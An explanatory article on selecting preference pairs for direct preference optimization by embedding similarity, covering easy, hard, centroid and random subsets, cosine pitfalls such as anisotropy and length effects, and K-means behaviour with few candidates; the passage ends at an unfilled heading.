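# Selecting preference pairs by embedding similarity: easy, hard, centroid and random subsets, and the evidence on training order

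## Preference pairs, direct preference optimization and the meaning of difficulty

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses and a label recording which one a judge preferred. The preferred response is called the chosen response and the other the rejected response. Developers train language models on such pairs to move them towards the kind of answer people want. The chosen response is not necessarily good. Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that both responses may be wrong and a model can still learn from the comparison.

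A model can write responses cheaply, but judging them is slow, and a handful of responses to one prompt already yields more pairs than most developers want to pay to have judged. One proposal is to select pairs by similarity. In *REAL*, Zhang, Molybog and colleagues (2024) turn each response into an embedding, a vector of numbers that represents the text, and measure how closely two embeddings align. The least similar pair for a prompt is the easy pair, and the most similar is the hard pair. A centroid pair consists of the responses nearest the centres of two clusters, and a random pair serves as the baseline. A separate proposal is to train on easy pairs first and hard ones later.

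### How a pair gets its label

A developer usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, training the model on example answers until it produces text of the same kind. The developer then samples K candidate responses to each prompt, either from the fine-tuned model or from a pool of different models. A judge, who may be a paid annotator or another language model, compares the candidates.

Annotators often rate their preference on a scale instead of just naming a winner. Lambert describes five-point scales with a tie in the middle and eight-point scales that don't allow ties. Training usually keeps only which response won, so a pair the annotator found obvious and one she nearly called a tie look identical in the training data.

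People also disagree about which response is better. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, about 40 screened contractors compared responses and agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A separate, unscreened group agreed 77.3% of the time. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports that its comparisons had no unambiguous right answer, "especially for pairs of similar outputs". Its authors agreed with each other on only about 60% of four-way comparisons, where guessing would give 25%.

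Each label costs little, but a large dataset is expensive. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project to build models that score responses, estimates that one human annotation takes 10 seconds to 5 minutes and costs $0.10 to $0.70. Its team of fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week, and the effort took roughly nine months. Lambert puts the price of a smaller contract with a data vendor at about $500,000, and expects the buyer to throw out a good part of the early batches. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) use a language model as the annotator in their experiments, but they still treat human labels as the bottleneck, especially in expert fields and less-resourced domains.

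K candidate responses form K(K−1)/2 different pairs, so three responses give 3 pairs, nine give 36 and thirty give 435. A developer can compare all the pairs by asking for a ranking. The InstructGPT contractors ranked four to nine responses at a time, which produces between 6 and 36 comparisons. Those comparisons overlap heavily, and when the team shuffled them into one dataset as if they were independent, the scoring model overfitted after a single pass. More often, a developer labels only one pair per prompt. Melikidze and colleagues generate thirty candidates, each from a different model, and collect one of the 435 possible comparisons.

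The method for choosing that one pair affects how many responses a judge must assess. Pairing the best of thirty responses with the worst requires assessing all thirty. UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, needs four assessments per prompt. A random pair needs only two, as does a pair chosen by any rule that can be applied before the judge reads anything, such as a similarity rule. *Annotation-Efficient Language Model Alignment via Diverse and Representative Response Texts* (2024) also selects responses before annotation, using embeddings to pick a few that are varied and representative and sending only those to be annotated.

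### From a label to a training signal

The usual account of where labels come from is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for the outcome of pairwise contests that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, its reward. The probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

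where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the difference in reward matters. With no difference the judge picks each response half the time; a lead of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. A lead of 0.2 gives 55%. On such pairs 45% of labels will be label errors, meaning that they record the reverse of what most people would choose, even if every annotator is careful.

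Developers used to fit a separate reward model to the labels and then train the language model against it by reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the separate model. They start from the goal that reinforcement learning pursues in this setting: make the expected reward high, minus a penalty for drifting away from a fixed starting point. That starting point is the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as supervised fine-tuning left it, and a number β sets the strength of the penalty. The model π that best meets this goal satisfies

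$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The awkward term is $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute in practice. But it depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both responses in a pair, and Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between them. It cancels. What remains is the implicit reward, β times the log of the ratio between a response's probability under the trained model and its probability under the reference model:

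$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Direct preference optimization (DPO) puts this into the Bradley-Terry formula and penalises the model when it gives the recorded label a low probability. For a chosen response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$, the loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y^+) - \hat r(x,y^-)\big),$$

and training lowers its average over all pairs.

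Here is one invented pair, with β = 0.1 and natural logarithms.

| Response | Log-probability, reference model | Log-probability, trained model | Change | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −40 | −34 | +6 | 0.6 |
| Rejected | −38 | −42 | −4 | −0.4 |

The difference in implicit reward is 1.0, so the model gives the recorded label a probability of σ(1.0) = 0.73, and the loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31. When training began, the trained model and the reference model were identical, so both implicit rewards were zero and the loss was log 2 = 0.69, as it is for any pair regardless of its text.

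Now suppose that the annotator had marked this pair the wrong way round. The difference becomes −1.0 and the loss 1.31. Rafailov and colleagues show that each update raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of $\sigma(\hat r(x,y^-) - \hat r(x,y^+))$. That weight is 0.27 for the correct label and 0.73 for the reversed one, so the reversed label gets nearly three times the weight. The weighting concentrates training on pairs that the model still ranks wrongly, and Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without it. But the loss doesn't separate wrong labels from correct ones that the model has yet to fit.

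The margin is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, averaged over test pairs held out of training. If three test pairs have differences of 1.0, 0.2 and −0.6, the margin is 0.2. If the first difference grows to 4.0, the margin rises to 1.2, but the model still ranks two of the three pairs correctly.

### Two intuitions about similar pairs

The case for similar pairs borrows from contrastive learning, a way of training embeddings. Training moves an item, the anchor, closer to another of the same kind and away from items of other kinds, the negatives. A negative that is already far from the anchor adds little. When a model is learning to tell tree species apart, for example, a picture of a palm doesn't help much with oaks. Robinson, Chuang and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples*, argue that the most useful negatives are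 those the embedding currently places close to the anchor, and they report better results on images, graphs and text when they favour these hard negatives. By the same reasoning, two responses that differ in only one respect should teach a model about that respect, whereas a good answer paired with gibberish teaches it to avoid gibberish, which a fine-tuned model mostly does already.

Research on contrastive learning also gives reasons to avoid hard examples. Contrastive methods often run without labels, so some supposed negatives, called false negatives, actually belong to the same class as the anchor. *Debiased Contrastive Learning* (Chuang, Robinson and colleagues, 2020) showed that false negatives lower accuracy, and that correcting for them improved a standard image method by 4.26% on one benchmark. Robinson and colleagues add that the items closest to the anchor are also the most likely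 to share its label, so the damage grows as negatives get harder. The same problem occurs in document search, where *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance* (Thakur, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used language models to find relevant passages that datasets had wrongly marked as irrelevant. Relabelling them improved search models by 0.7 to 1.4 points on a standard measure of ranking quality. *ARHN* (2026) still describes false negatives as a persistent source of noise in document search. The equivalent problem for preference pairs occurs when an annotator more or less guesses between two nearly identical answers.

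Neither intuition carries over automatically from contrastive learning to DPO. The contrastive loss is computed from the similarity between embeddings, so a close negative produces a large loss by construction. The DPO loss is computed from the probabilities of the responses, and every pair starts at a loss of 0.69, however similar its responses are. Labelling errors also have different effects, since a false negative pushes apart two items that belong together, while a reversed preference label pushes the model towards the worse answer. In the Bradley-Terry model, the chance of a reversed label depends on the difference in reward between the two responses, not on their similarity. The argument against hard pairs must therefore also assume that responses with similar embeddings tend to be close in quality. This is plausible for two samples from the same model, but it is an empirical claim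 and will fail for some kinds of prompt.

### Which pairs, and in what order

Selection decides which pairs enter the training set, and ordering decides the sequence in which the model trains on them. A sequence based on difficulty is called a curriculum. *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients* (2026) describes a curriculum for reasoning problems in which a judge model grades how distinct the two solutions in each pair are. Training starts with clear pairs and moves on to subtle ones, where the rejected solution follows a sophisticated but flawed argument.

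Selecting pairs and ordering them require different experiments. Testing a selection rule means training models on different subsets of equal size, each in shuffled order, while testing an ordering means training models on the same pairs in different sequences. If a model trained only on easy pairs beats one trained only on hard pairs, it does not follow that easy pairs should come first, because a model trained on easy pairs first is still trained on the hard pairs later, including those with wrong labels. Nor does a successful curriculum support discarding the hard pairs, since training on them may have contributed to the result.

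### Three things that "difficult" can mean

Researchers define a pair's difficulty in at least three ways. The first is embedding similarity, which easy and hard refer to here. The second is the reward gap, the difference between the scores that a judge or a reward model gives the two responses. A small gap means the responses are close in quality. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) uses this measure. It picks seven responses spread along the range of reward scores for each prompt, forms all 21 pairs, and trains a separate model on each of the 21 resulting datasets. The third measure is loss, which is high when a model trained on other preference data ranks the pair wrongly or with little confidence.

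These can differ in ordinary cases. For example, two responses to a question about how much paracetamol an adult may take in a day could be identical except that one gives the limit as 4 grams and the other as 40.

| Invented pair | Embedding similarity | Reward gap | Loss under a model trained on other preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two near-identical answers, one with a wrong dose | Very high: a hard pair | Large | High, if the model scores the two about alike |
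| A sonnet and a limerick about autumn, equally good | Low: an easy pair | Near zero | Around 0.69, the value for a coin flip |
| A clear answer and a rude, irrelevant one | Low: an easy pair | Large | Low |

A pharmacist would label the first pair in seconds and with complete confidence, and it may be the most valuable of the three. A rule that drops hard pairs to avoid label errors would drop it. Label errors are still a concern, because a tired annotator skimming for tone might well miss the extra zero. The poems are an easy pair, but their label means almost nothing.

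Some methods combine the measures. *DCRM* (2025) scores a pair on both the distance between its responses and their reward gap, whereas the conventional choice is the largest gap alone. Researchers who agree on a measure can still disagree about whether to prefer large or small values. Melikidze and colleagues look for pairs with a large predicted gap in quality. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, rank unlabelled pairs by the difference in the model's own implicit rewards, and find that annotating pairs with small differences generally works better than annotating pairs with large differences or random pairs.

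The measures also become available at different times. Computing the loss on a pair requires a label, so researchers can use loss to filter an existing dataset but not to choose which pairs to send to annotators. A reward gap requires a judge or a scoring model already trained on preferences. Embedding similarity requires only the responses and a model that turns them into vectors.

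## Measuring how similar two responses are

A language model represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a list of numbers called a hidden state, which it revises layer by layer. Zhang and colleagues run each response, without its prompt, through the model they are about to align. They take the hidden states from the last layer, which the model uses to predict the next token, and average them over the response's tokens to get the response embedding. The embedding has as many coordinates as a single hidden state, so short and long responses produce vectors of the same size.

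For a response of $S$ tokens with hidden states $h_1, \dots, h_S$, the embedding and the cosine similarity of two embeddings are

$$e = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{i=1}^{S} h_i, \qquad \cos(e_1, e_2) = \frac{e_1 \cdot e_2}{\lVert e_1 \rVert \, \lVert e_2 \rVert}.$$

Real hidden states have thousands of coordinates. Here are three invented responses with only three.

| Response | Hidden states of its tokens | Embedding |
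|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1, 0), (1, 3, 0) | (2, 2, 0) |
| B | (4, 0, 1), (2, 1, 0), (0, 2, 2) | (2, 1, 1) |
| C | (0, 1, 3), (0, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 2) |

For A and B, the inner product is 2×2 + 2×1 + 0×1 = 6 and the vectors have lengths √8 and √6, so the cosine is 6/√48 = 0.87. The cosine is 0.32 for A and C and 0.55 for B and C. A and B are therefore the hard pair, and A and C are the easy pair. Doubling every coordinate of A would not change these cosines, because they depend only on the directions of the vectors.

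### Why the prompt stays out

Zhang and colleagues want embeddings that stay valid throughout training. DPO changes π(y|x), the probability of a response given its prompt. By Bayes' rule, this is proportional to π(x|y)π(y). They assume that π(y), the probability of the response without a prompt, hardly changes because the model learnt it from the far larger pretraining data. If so, a developer can embed every response just once, before training. They also prove that if the next-token probabilities stay fixed, the raw scores behind them can shift only by a common constant. But the proof assumes that the probabilities are fixed, and DPO updates the weights that produce them.

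Another reason to exclude the prompt's tokens from the average is that they would dominate it. Two 50-token answers to a 450-token question would share 90% of their hidden states, however different the answers were.

If a response is embedded without its prompt, the vector can't record whether it answers the question. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, someone asks whether other people get sad that there will never be enough time to learn everything. The reply begins "All the time" and goes on to imagine an afterlife spent in a library. Embedded alone, it is just a text about libraries and the afterlife. As a compromise, a developer could run the prompt and response together and average the hidden states over only the response's tokens. Those hidden states would depend on the prompt, but they would also depend on the conditional probabilities that DPO is meant to change.

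### How far the embeddings stay put

Zhang and colleagues tested their assumption by training a model on the full dataset and saving six checkpoints, 1,000 steps apart. They compared embeddings made with and without the prompt, and report that the coordinates of a response embedded alone changed extremely little. They also tracked the cosine similarity of 20 pairs and found that its distribution stayed consistent over time.

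Twenty pairs are too few to show much, even if none of them moved by an amount that mattered. If 14% of all pairs were unstable, a random sample of 20 would still contain no unstable pair about one time in twenty, and 14% of a dataset of 44,000 pairs is roughly 6,000. The distribution could also stay the same while individual pairs swapped places within it, and a selection rule depends on each pair's position.

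The first version of the paper also reports correlations of 0.7 to 0.85 between embeddings from the base model and from the aligned one. Zhang and colleagues regard the two as very similar, but the correlation looks weaker for sorting pairs. If the pairs' similarity scores were correlated equally strongly and were roughly normally distributed, between 18% and 25% of pairs would move across the median when a developer re-embedded them with the aligned model.

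A stable score may also be measuring the wrong thing. The number of words in a response is perfectly stable across checkpoints.

### Which model, and which tokens

Using the model's own hidden states requires only one pass per response and no second model, and researchers also use these states to predict when training on a pair will go wrong. But pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token, which doesn't require texts with similar meanings to have hidden states with high cosine similarity. The alternative is a sentence encoder, which is trained, usually by contrastive learning, to place similar texts close together.

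The two kinds of model produce very different numbers. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, embedded a large sample of Reddit comments in three ways. One was to average the last hidden states of DeBERTa, a language model with no training in sentence similarity, which gave random pairs of comments an average cosine of 0.924. With two sentence encoders, BGE and mpnet, the averages were 0.520 and 0.111. A score of 0.6 would therefore be very low for DeBERTa and high for mpnet.

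Averaging also seems to lose less in models trained to produce embeddings. The mean of a text's token vectors gives their centre but not their spread, so two quite different sets of vectors can have the same mean. *Why Mean Pooling Works* (2026) reports that a text's token vectors tend to lie closer together in fine-tuned text encoders than in their base models, particularly in the later layers, so there is less spread to lose.

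Some developers represent a response by its last token's hidden state alone. In most models that generate text, a token's hidden state depends only on that token and those before it, so only the last one draws on the whole response. An average includes many states computed from only the early part of the response. However, the model uses the last state to predict the next token, so a stock closing line offering further help might influence that state more than the rest of the response does.

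Last-token pooling doesn't remove the influence of length either. In *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, Mitra and Kumar (2026) compared it with mean pooling in CLIP, a model that matches captions to images. Caption length explained 21% of the variation in similarity when they used the final token and less than 1% when they averaged. But CLIP's contrastive training makes it a poor guide to the hidden states of a model like Llama, where averaging also has a serious length problem.

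### The narrow cone

DeBERTa gives unrelated comments a cosine of 0.924 because its vectors all point in roughly the same direction, a property called anisotropy. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured it by averaging the cosines between random words from different sentences in three early language models, BERT, ELMo and GPT-2. The average would be zero if the vectors pointed evenly in all directions. In GPT-2 it was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and rose to almost 1 in the last layer, which is the layer Zhang and colleagues use in their own models.

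More recent models have the same property. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports average cosine similarities above 0.90 between unrelated questions in several Qwen models.

A raw cosine therefore means little without a baseline. Ethayarajh gives the example of a model in which two random words have an average cosine of 0.99. In that model, two words with a cosine of 0.95 would be unusually different. He corrects for this by subtracting the random-pair average, and the code-switching study does the same for each model and layer. This makes scores easier to interpret and compare across models. It doesn't affect selection within one model, because subtracting the same number from every cosine leaves their order unchanged.

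Yet the shared direction can change the order. Suppose that the model in the worked example adds (20, 0, 0) to every embedding.

| Pair | Original cosine | Cosine with the shared vector added |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.866 | 0.998 |
| A and C | 0.316 | 0.994 |
| B and C | 0.548 | 0.999 |

The scores now differ only in the third decimal place, and the hard pair has changed from A and B to B and C. The first coordinate is so large in every vector that differences in it barely change the direction, and the other two coordinates determine the ranking. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found a similar effect in real models, where a small number of "rogue dimensions" dominate the cosine between any two tokens.

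Researchers disagree about how to measure anisotropy and whether it is a defect. *IsoScore* (2021) argues that the average cosine of random pairs doesn't measure how evenly vectors fill a space, and that even highly anisotropic embeddings need not form a narrow cone. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) suggests that anisotropy may reflect a kind of compression that helps large models generalise. Even if both are right, raw cosine may still be a poor way to rank pairs, because a direction that helps a model predict text can distort a comparison between two answers.

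### Long responses look alike

Mitra and Kumar show how a shared direction makes cosine depend on length. They treat each token's hidden state as a shared vector μ plus random noise. Averaging over n tokens leaves μ intact and shrinks the noise by a factor of √n, so the embeddings of long responses end up close to μ and therefore close to one another, whatever the responses are about. For two unrelated texts of m and n tokens, the expected cosine is approximately

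$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{(1+\rho/m)(1+\rho/n)}},$$

where ρ is the squared size of the noise relative to that of the shared vector. With ρ = 1, two single tokens have a cosine of 0.5. Two unrelated 10-token responses score 0.91, two unrelated 100-token responses score 0.99, and one of each scores 0.95. The formula treats tokens as independent, which words in a sentence are not, so the noise in a real response should average out more slowly.

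Liu and Shu tested the effect on real text by cutting the same 20,000 comments to different lengths. Under DeBERTa, the mean cosine similarity rose from 0.904 at ten words to 0.968 at 150. Under BGE it rose from 0.452 to 0.612, so using a sentence encoder does not always prevent the effect. Under mpnet it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151 with no steady trend.

An earlier study by Liu reported that conservative comments on Reddit grew more alike after late 2022, while liberal ones did not. When two researchers replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, regardless of topic, author or date, 81% of the difference between the two groups remained.

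Text length also affects the cosine similarity of a language model's own hidden states. Mitra and Kumar averaged Mistral-7B's hidden states over each English sentence and over its French or German translation, then took the cosine between the two averages. Although the sentences in each pair meant the same thing, the ratio of their lengths explained 23% of the variation in cosine for French and 33% for German. They recommend replacing the cosine with centred kernel alignment, but that method compares two texts position by position, and two free-form answers to one prompt don't have matching positions.

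Among several answers to a prompt, the hard pair tends to be two long answers, while the easy pair tends to include a short one. If annotators also tend to prefer longer answers, they will label the easy pair confidently for a reason unrelated to what either answer claims.

The usual correction is centring, which subtracts the average embedding from every embedding before taking cosines. Unlike subtracting a baseline from the scores, centring can change the order of the scores, but it doesn't remove the length effect. After centring, Liu and Shu found a DeBERTa similarity of 0.337 at ten words, 0.026 at forty and 0.321 at 150, because very short and very long comments are in separate regions away from the average. They prefer to compare texts within bands of similar length.

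### Same words, opposite stance

Format and vocabulary can also distort a similarity score, and there is direct evidence that vocabulary does. When a recipe is written as a numbered list, its digits and line breaks count toward the average just as its ingredients do, so it may score as less similar to the same recipe in prose than to a list of instructions for changing a tyre.

Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026), in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, wanted to know whether a person tends to agree with texts whose embeddings lie close to that of her own opinion. They took opinions that people had written in surveys and on online deliberation platforms, about subjects such as abortion and campus protests, and had GPT-4o write two new versions of each. One version, the match, kept the opinion and changed the wording. The other, the distractor, kept most of the wording and reversed the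 opinion. This produced 875 hard triplets, each consisting of an original, a match and a distractor. (Hard refers here to the triplets' design and not to hard pairs.)

In one triplet, the original response is that something should be legal and that religion has no place in politics. The distractor changes "legal" to "illegal" and gives religion a place in politics. The match is a call for secular legislation, worded quite differently from the original. With Sentence-T5-XL, a widely used encoder, the distractor's cosine similarity to the original is 0.87, while the match's is only 0.82.

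Blair and colleagues counted how often each encoder placed the match closer than the distractor. They also tested the encoders on ordinary triplets, each containing a participant's own text, a statement she rated higher and one she rated lower.

| Encoder | Correct on ordinary triplets | Correct on hard triplets |
|---|---|---|
| sentence-T5-XL | 65.2% | 48.3% |
| e5-large-v2 | 60.4% | 26.7% |
| BGE-large | 59.2% | 6.3% |
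| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 57.8% | 8.2% |

Three of the four encoders ranked the distractor higher between 70% and 95% of the time. The fourth, sentence-T5-XL, was close to the 50% expected from guessing.

The triplets were designed to be adversarial, so these failure rates don't apply to ordinary text. On the platforms where participants voted for or against statements, they approved of the fifth of statements closest to their own text 15 to 20 percentage points more often than the fifth furthest away. Blair and colleagues attribute almost all of this signal to the fact that people who agree tend to use similar words. Their study also concerns agreement with opinions rather than the quality of answers, and it tests separate encoders, whereas Zhang and colleagues use a generative model's hidden states.

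Even so, the result is especially relevant to hard pairs. Two answers from the same model to the same prompt often share most of their wording, and that is when these encoders failed to detect a reversed claim. The two paracetamol answers that differ only in the dose are an extreme case.

The embeddings contain the relevant information, but cosine similarity gives it little weight. Blair and colleagues used participants' votes to find the 20 directions that best predicted agreement on each topic. With those directions and no change to the encoder, sentence-T5-XL reached 77.6% accuracy on ordinary triplets and 81.1% on hard ones. That method needs labels, which a developer doesn't yet have when choosing pairs. Fine-tuning the encoder on 750 synthetic triplets needed no human votes, and it raised accuracy from 48.3% to 80.0% on hard triplets but only from 65.2% to 68.6% on ordinary ones.

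### Checks before using the scores

A developer can test a similarity score before buying labels, starting with the spread of the cosines. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) averages the cosine over 10,000 random pairs of code samples, and the same calculation works for responses to unrelated prompts. The paper also divides the length of the average embedding by the embeddings' average length. A ratio near 1 means the embeddings point in nearly the same direction. In the worked example, adding the shared vector raises this ratio from 0.85 to 0.999.

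Cosine scores can still be useful when their baseline is high. The gap between the highest and lowest cosine among each prompt's candidate responses matters more. If deleting a greeting or reformatting a list changes a score by as much as that gap, the ranking is mostly noise.

The scores also need checking against length. Correlating each pair's cosine with the difference between its two lengths can miss the effect that Mitra and Kumar describe, since two 100-token responses score higher than two 10-token ones even though the lengths within each pair are equal. It is better to include 1/m + 1/n as well, which falls as either response gets longer. A developer can also use Liu and Shu's substitution here, replacing each response with an equally long response to an unrelated prompt, recomputing the cosine, and averaging over several draws. If the substitutes largely reproduce the original ranking,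 that ranking is based on length.

Finally, a developer can embed the same responses with a second encoder and count how often both encoders rank the same pair as hardest and the same pair as easiest. Four candidates form six pairs, so two unrelated scores would match about 17% of the time on each. Agreement near that level means the subsets depend more on the choice of encoder than on the responses. High agreement is harder to interpret, because encoders can have the same fault. All-mpnet-base-v2 showed almost no length effect in Liu and Shu's test, but both it and BGE-large got more than 90% of the hard triplets wrong. Two such encoders would often both score a claim and its reversal as near-duplicates, and a developer would find this out only by reading some of the highest-scoring pairs.

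## Forming the easy, hard, centroid and random subsets

After embedding the responses, a developer can choose pairs with a few simple rules, which depend on how many responses each prompt has. If there are several, she picks one pair for every prompt. Many existing datasets have only two responses per prompt, in which case she can only choose which prompts to keep. Zhang and colleagues formed subsets in both ways, using a different dataset for each.

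### Several candidates per prompt

Suppose a prompt has K candidate responses with embeddings $e_1, \dots, e_K$. The rules for the hard and easy pairs are then

$$\text{hard} = \arg\max_{i<j} \cos(e_i, e_j), \qquad \text{easy} = \arg\min_{i<j} \cos(e_i, e_j).$$

The random rule sometimes returns the hard pair or the easy one.

The centroid rule first divides the candidates into two clusters with K-means. This algorithm starts from two guesses at the cluster centres, assigns each response to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the average of its cluster, and repeats until nothing changes. It is looking for the clusters $C_1$ and $C_2$, with averages $u_1$ and $u_2$, that minimise

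$$\sum_{i \in C_1} \lVert e_i - u_1 \rVert^2 + \sum_{i \in C_2} \lVert e_i - u_2 \rVert^2.$$

The rule selects the response nearest each centre, because an average of several embeddings rarely matches the embedding of an actual response. Zhang and colleagues added it to balance the similarity of the responses against the risk of label errors.

In an invented example, a prompt has six responses whose embeddings are unit vectors in a plane at 0, 12, 25, 70, 80 and 110 degrees. The cosine similarity of two responses is the cosine of the angle between them.

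| Rule | Responses chosen | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 70° and 80° | 0.985 |
| Easy | 0° and 110° | −0.342 |
| Centroid | 12° and 80° | 0.375 |
| Random | Any of the 15 pairs | 0.519 on average |

K-means puts the first three responses in one cluster and the last three in the other. The centres point towards about 12 and 87 degrees, so the responses nearest to them are those at 12 and 80 degrees.

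The hard pair is only slightly more similar than the responses at 0 and 12 degrees, which have a cosine of 0.978. If the response at 80 degrees moved to 83, the responses at 0 and 12 degrees would become the hard pair, even though neither had changed. Small errors in the embeddings can therefore make the hard rule select a pair with a different topic or style.

The easy rule is sensitive to stray responses. Suppose the model also produces a gibberish response at 200 degrees. The easy pair becomes 25 and 200, with a cosine of −0.996. The centroid pair becomes 12 and 110, which leaves the gibberish out. But if the sensible answers all lie close together, K-means gives the stray a cluster of its own, and the centroid pair has to include it.

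### Three candidates, or four

The centroid rule behaves oddly when there are few candidate responses. This matters for the published evidence because most of the prompts Zhang and colleagues kept for their test have three responses, and the rest have four. The prompts come from SHP-2, a dataset of Reddit posts with comments as the responses and readers' votes as the labels.

With three responses, K-means must put two in one cluster and leave the third alone. The lone response is its own centre and adds nothing to the sum that K-means minimises. The other two, a and b, have their centre at the midpoint between them, so each is half their distance away from it. If the embeddings have length 1, their contribution is

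$$2\left(\frac{\lVert a-b \rVert}{2}\right)^2 = \frac{\lVert a-b \rVert^2}{2} = 1 - \cos(a,b).$$

This is smallest for the pair with the highest cosine, which is the hard pair, so the best clustering always groups those two responses. Both are equally far from their midpoint, so the rule doesn't determine which one to select. Pairing the selected response with the third gives either the easy pair or the pair of intermediate similarity.

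| Pair, with three candidates | Centroid rule, ties broken by a coin | Random rule |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Middle | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Hard | 0 | 1/3 |

Zhang and colleagues note that with three responses their centroid subset overlaps with the random and easy subsets but not with the hard one. On these prompts the centroid rule amounts to removing the hard pair and drawing one of the others at random. If it beats the random rule, that is probably because it avoids hard pairs. The result can't show that responses near cluster centres are more representative, because no response is nearer its cluster's centre than another in the same cluster.

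When two items tie, code usually takes the first one, or whichever one a rounding error puts ahead, and rarely chooses at random. If a dataset lists each post's comments from most to least upvoted, taking the first would fill the centroid subset with popular comments. Shuffling the candidates before clustering removes that bias, though rounding errors can still decide some ties.

One of the two conditions the derivation depends on is that the embeddings have length 1. Otherwise, K-means joins the two closest responses, which may not be the pair with the highest cosine. For example, with embeddings (1, 0), (1, 1) and (10, 1), the first and third have the highest cosine, 0.995, but K-means joins the first and second because they are much closer together. The centroid rule then pairs the third response with one of those two, and half the time it returns the hard pair.

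The other condition is that K-means finds the best clustering, which it doesn't always do. For example, if three responses lie at 0, 50 and 90 degrees, the last two are the hard pair. If K-means starts with its centres on those two, the response at 0 joins the one at 50, and their new centre lies at 25 degrees. The response at 50 is nearer to that centre than to the one at 90, so the algorithm stops there. The centroid pair is then either 0 and 90 or 50 and 90, and the latter is the hard pair. In general, K-means recovers from starting on the hard pair only if the third response is more than twice as far from the nearer of the two as they are from each other.

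If K-means picks two of the three responses at random as its starting centres, it starts on the hard pair a third of the time and, in this example, returns the hard pair one time in six. The common K-means++ method, which favours starting centres that are far apart, reduces the one in six to about one in ten. But a developer with so few candidates doesn't need K-means, because a program can try every way of splitting them into two groups. There are only 3 ways to split three responses, 7 for four and 31 for six. For thirty responses there are more than 500 million, so the usual remedy is to run K-means from several starting points and keep the best result.

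With four candidates, even the best clustering can produce the hard pair. Responses at 0, 40, 70 and 110 degrees divide into {0, 40} and {70, 110}. The two responses in each cluster are equally close to its centroid, so the four pairs that take one response from each cluster are equally likely. These include the hard pair, 40 and 70, which are the closest two responses, and the easy pair, 0 and 110.

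### One pair per prompt

When a dataset has only two responses for each prompt, each prompt gives only one possible pair. Zhang and colleagues worked with such a dataset, HH-RLHF, which is Anthropic's collection of human comparisons and has separate parts for helpfulness and harmlessness. For each part, they calculated the cosine similarity between the two responses in every pair, sorted the pairs by similarity, and split them at the median. The more similar half became the hard subset and the less similar half the easy subset. The random subset was half of all the pairs, drawn at random. Each training subset had about 21,000 or 22,000 pairs.

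With only two responses per prompt, there is no distinct centroid subset. Each response would be its own cluster, so every prompt's centroid pair would be the pair it already has.

Whether a pair counts as easy or hard also depends on the other pairs in the dataset. If four prompts have pairs with cosines of 0.97, 0.95, 0.94 and 0.70, the third pair counts as easy, although its cosine is much closer to the second pair's than to the fourth's. Pairs near the median can switch between easy and hard when the developer adds data or uses another model's embeddings. Zhang and colleagues embedded the pairs separately with each of the three models they were going to train, so the models didn't necessarily train on the same easy pairs.

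The random half shares about half its pairs with the easy subset and the rest with the hard one. Because of this overlap, any effect of similarity will look smaller when comparing easy with random than when comparing easy with hard.

The more serious problem is that the easy and hard subsets contain different prompts. A request for a short fact and a request for a bedtime story may differ in how similar their answers tend to be. Because cosine similarity tends to rise with length, the hard half may also contain more prompts that call for long answers. A difference between models trained on the two halves could then come from the prompts. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues turned to SHP-2, where every subset draws on the same prompts. A developer with only one pair per prompt could reduce the problem by grouping prompts by topic and response length, then splitting each group at its own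 median similarity.

From SHP-2, Zhang and colleagues excluded pairs in which the higher-voted comment had less than 1.5 times the score of the other. This removes many of the pairs with close scores, where the votes are least reliable. But the filter requires knowing the votes, so someone choosing which pairs to send to annotators couldn't apply it first. The experiment therefore compares the four rules on cleaner data than they would be applied to in practice.

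The paper also contains two errors that could mislead anyone reimplementing the rules. The first version prints the formulas for hard and easy with their inequalities reversed, so the formula for the hard subset selects the least similar pair, although the surrounding text defines both subsets correctly. In the appendix's description of the median split, the pairs are sorted by descending similarity and both halves are called easy. The first half should be called hard, because it holds the most similar pairs. Changing the second "easy" to "hard" instead would swap the subsets. A quick check is to compare average cosines, which should be highest in the hard subset, lower in the random one and lowest in the easy one.

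### Typical responses and varied negatives

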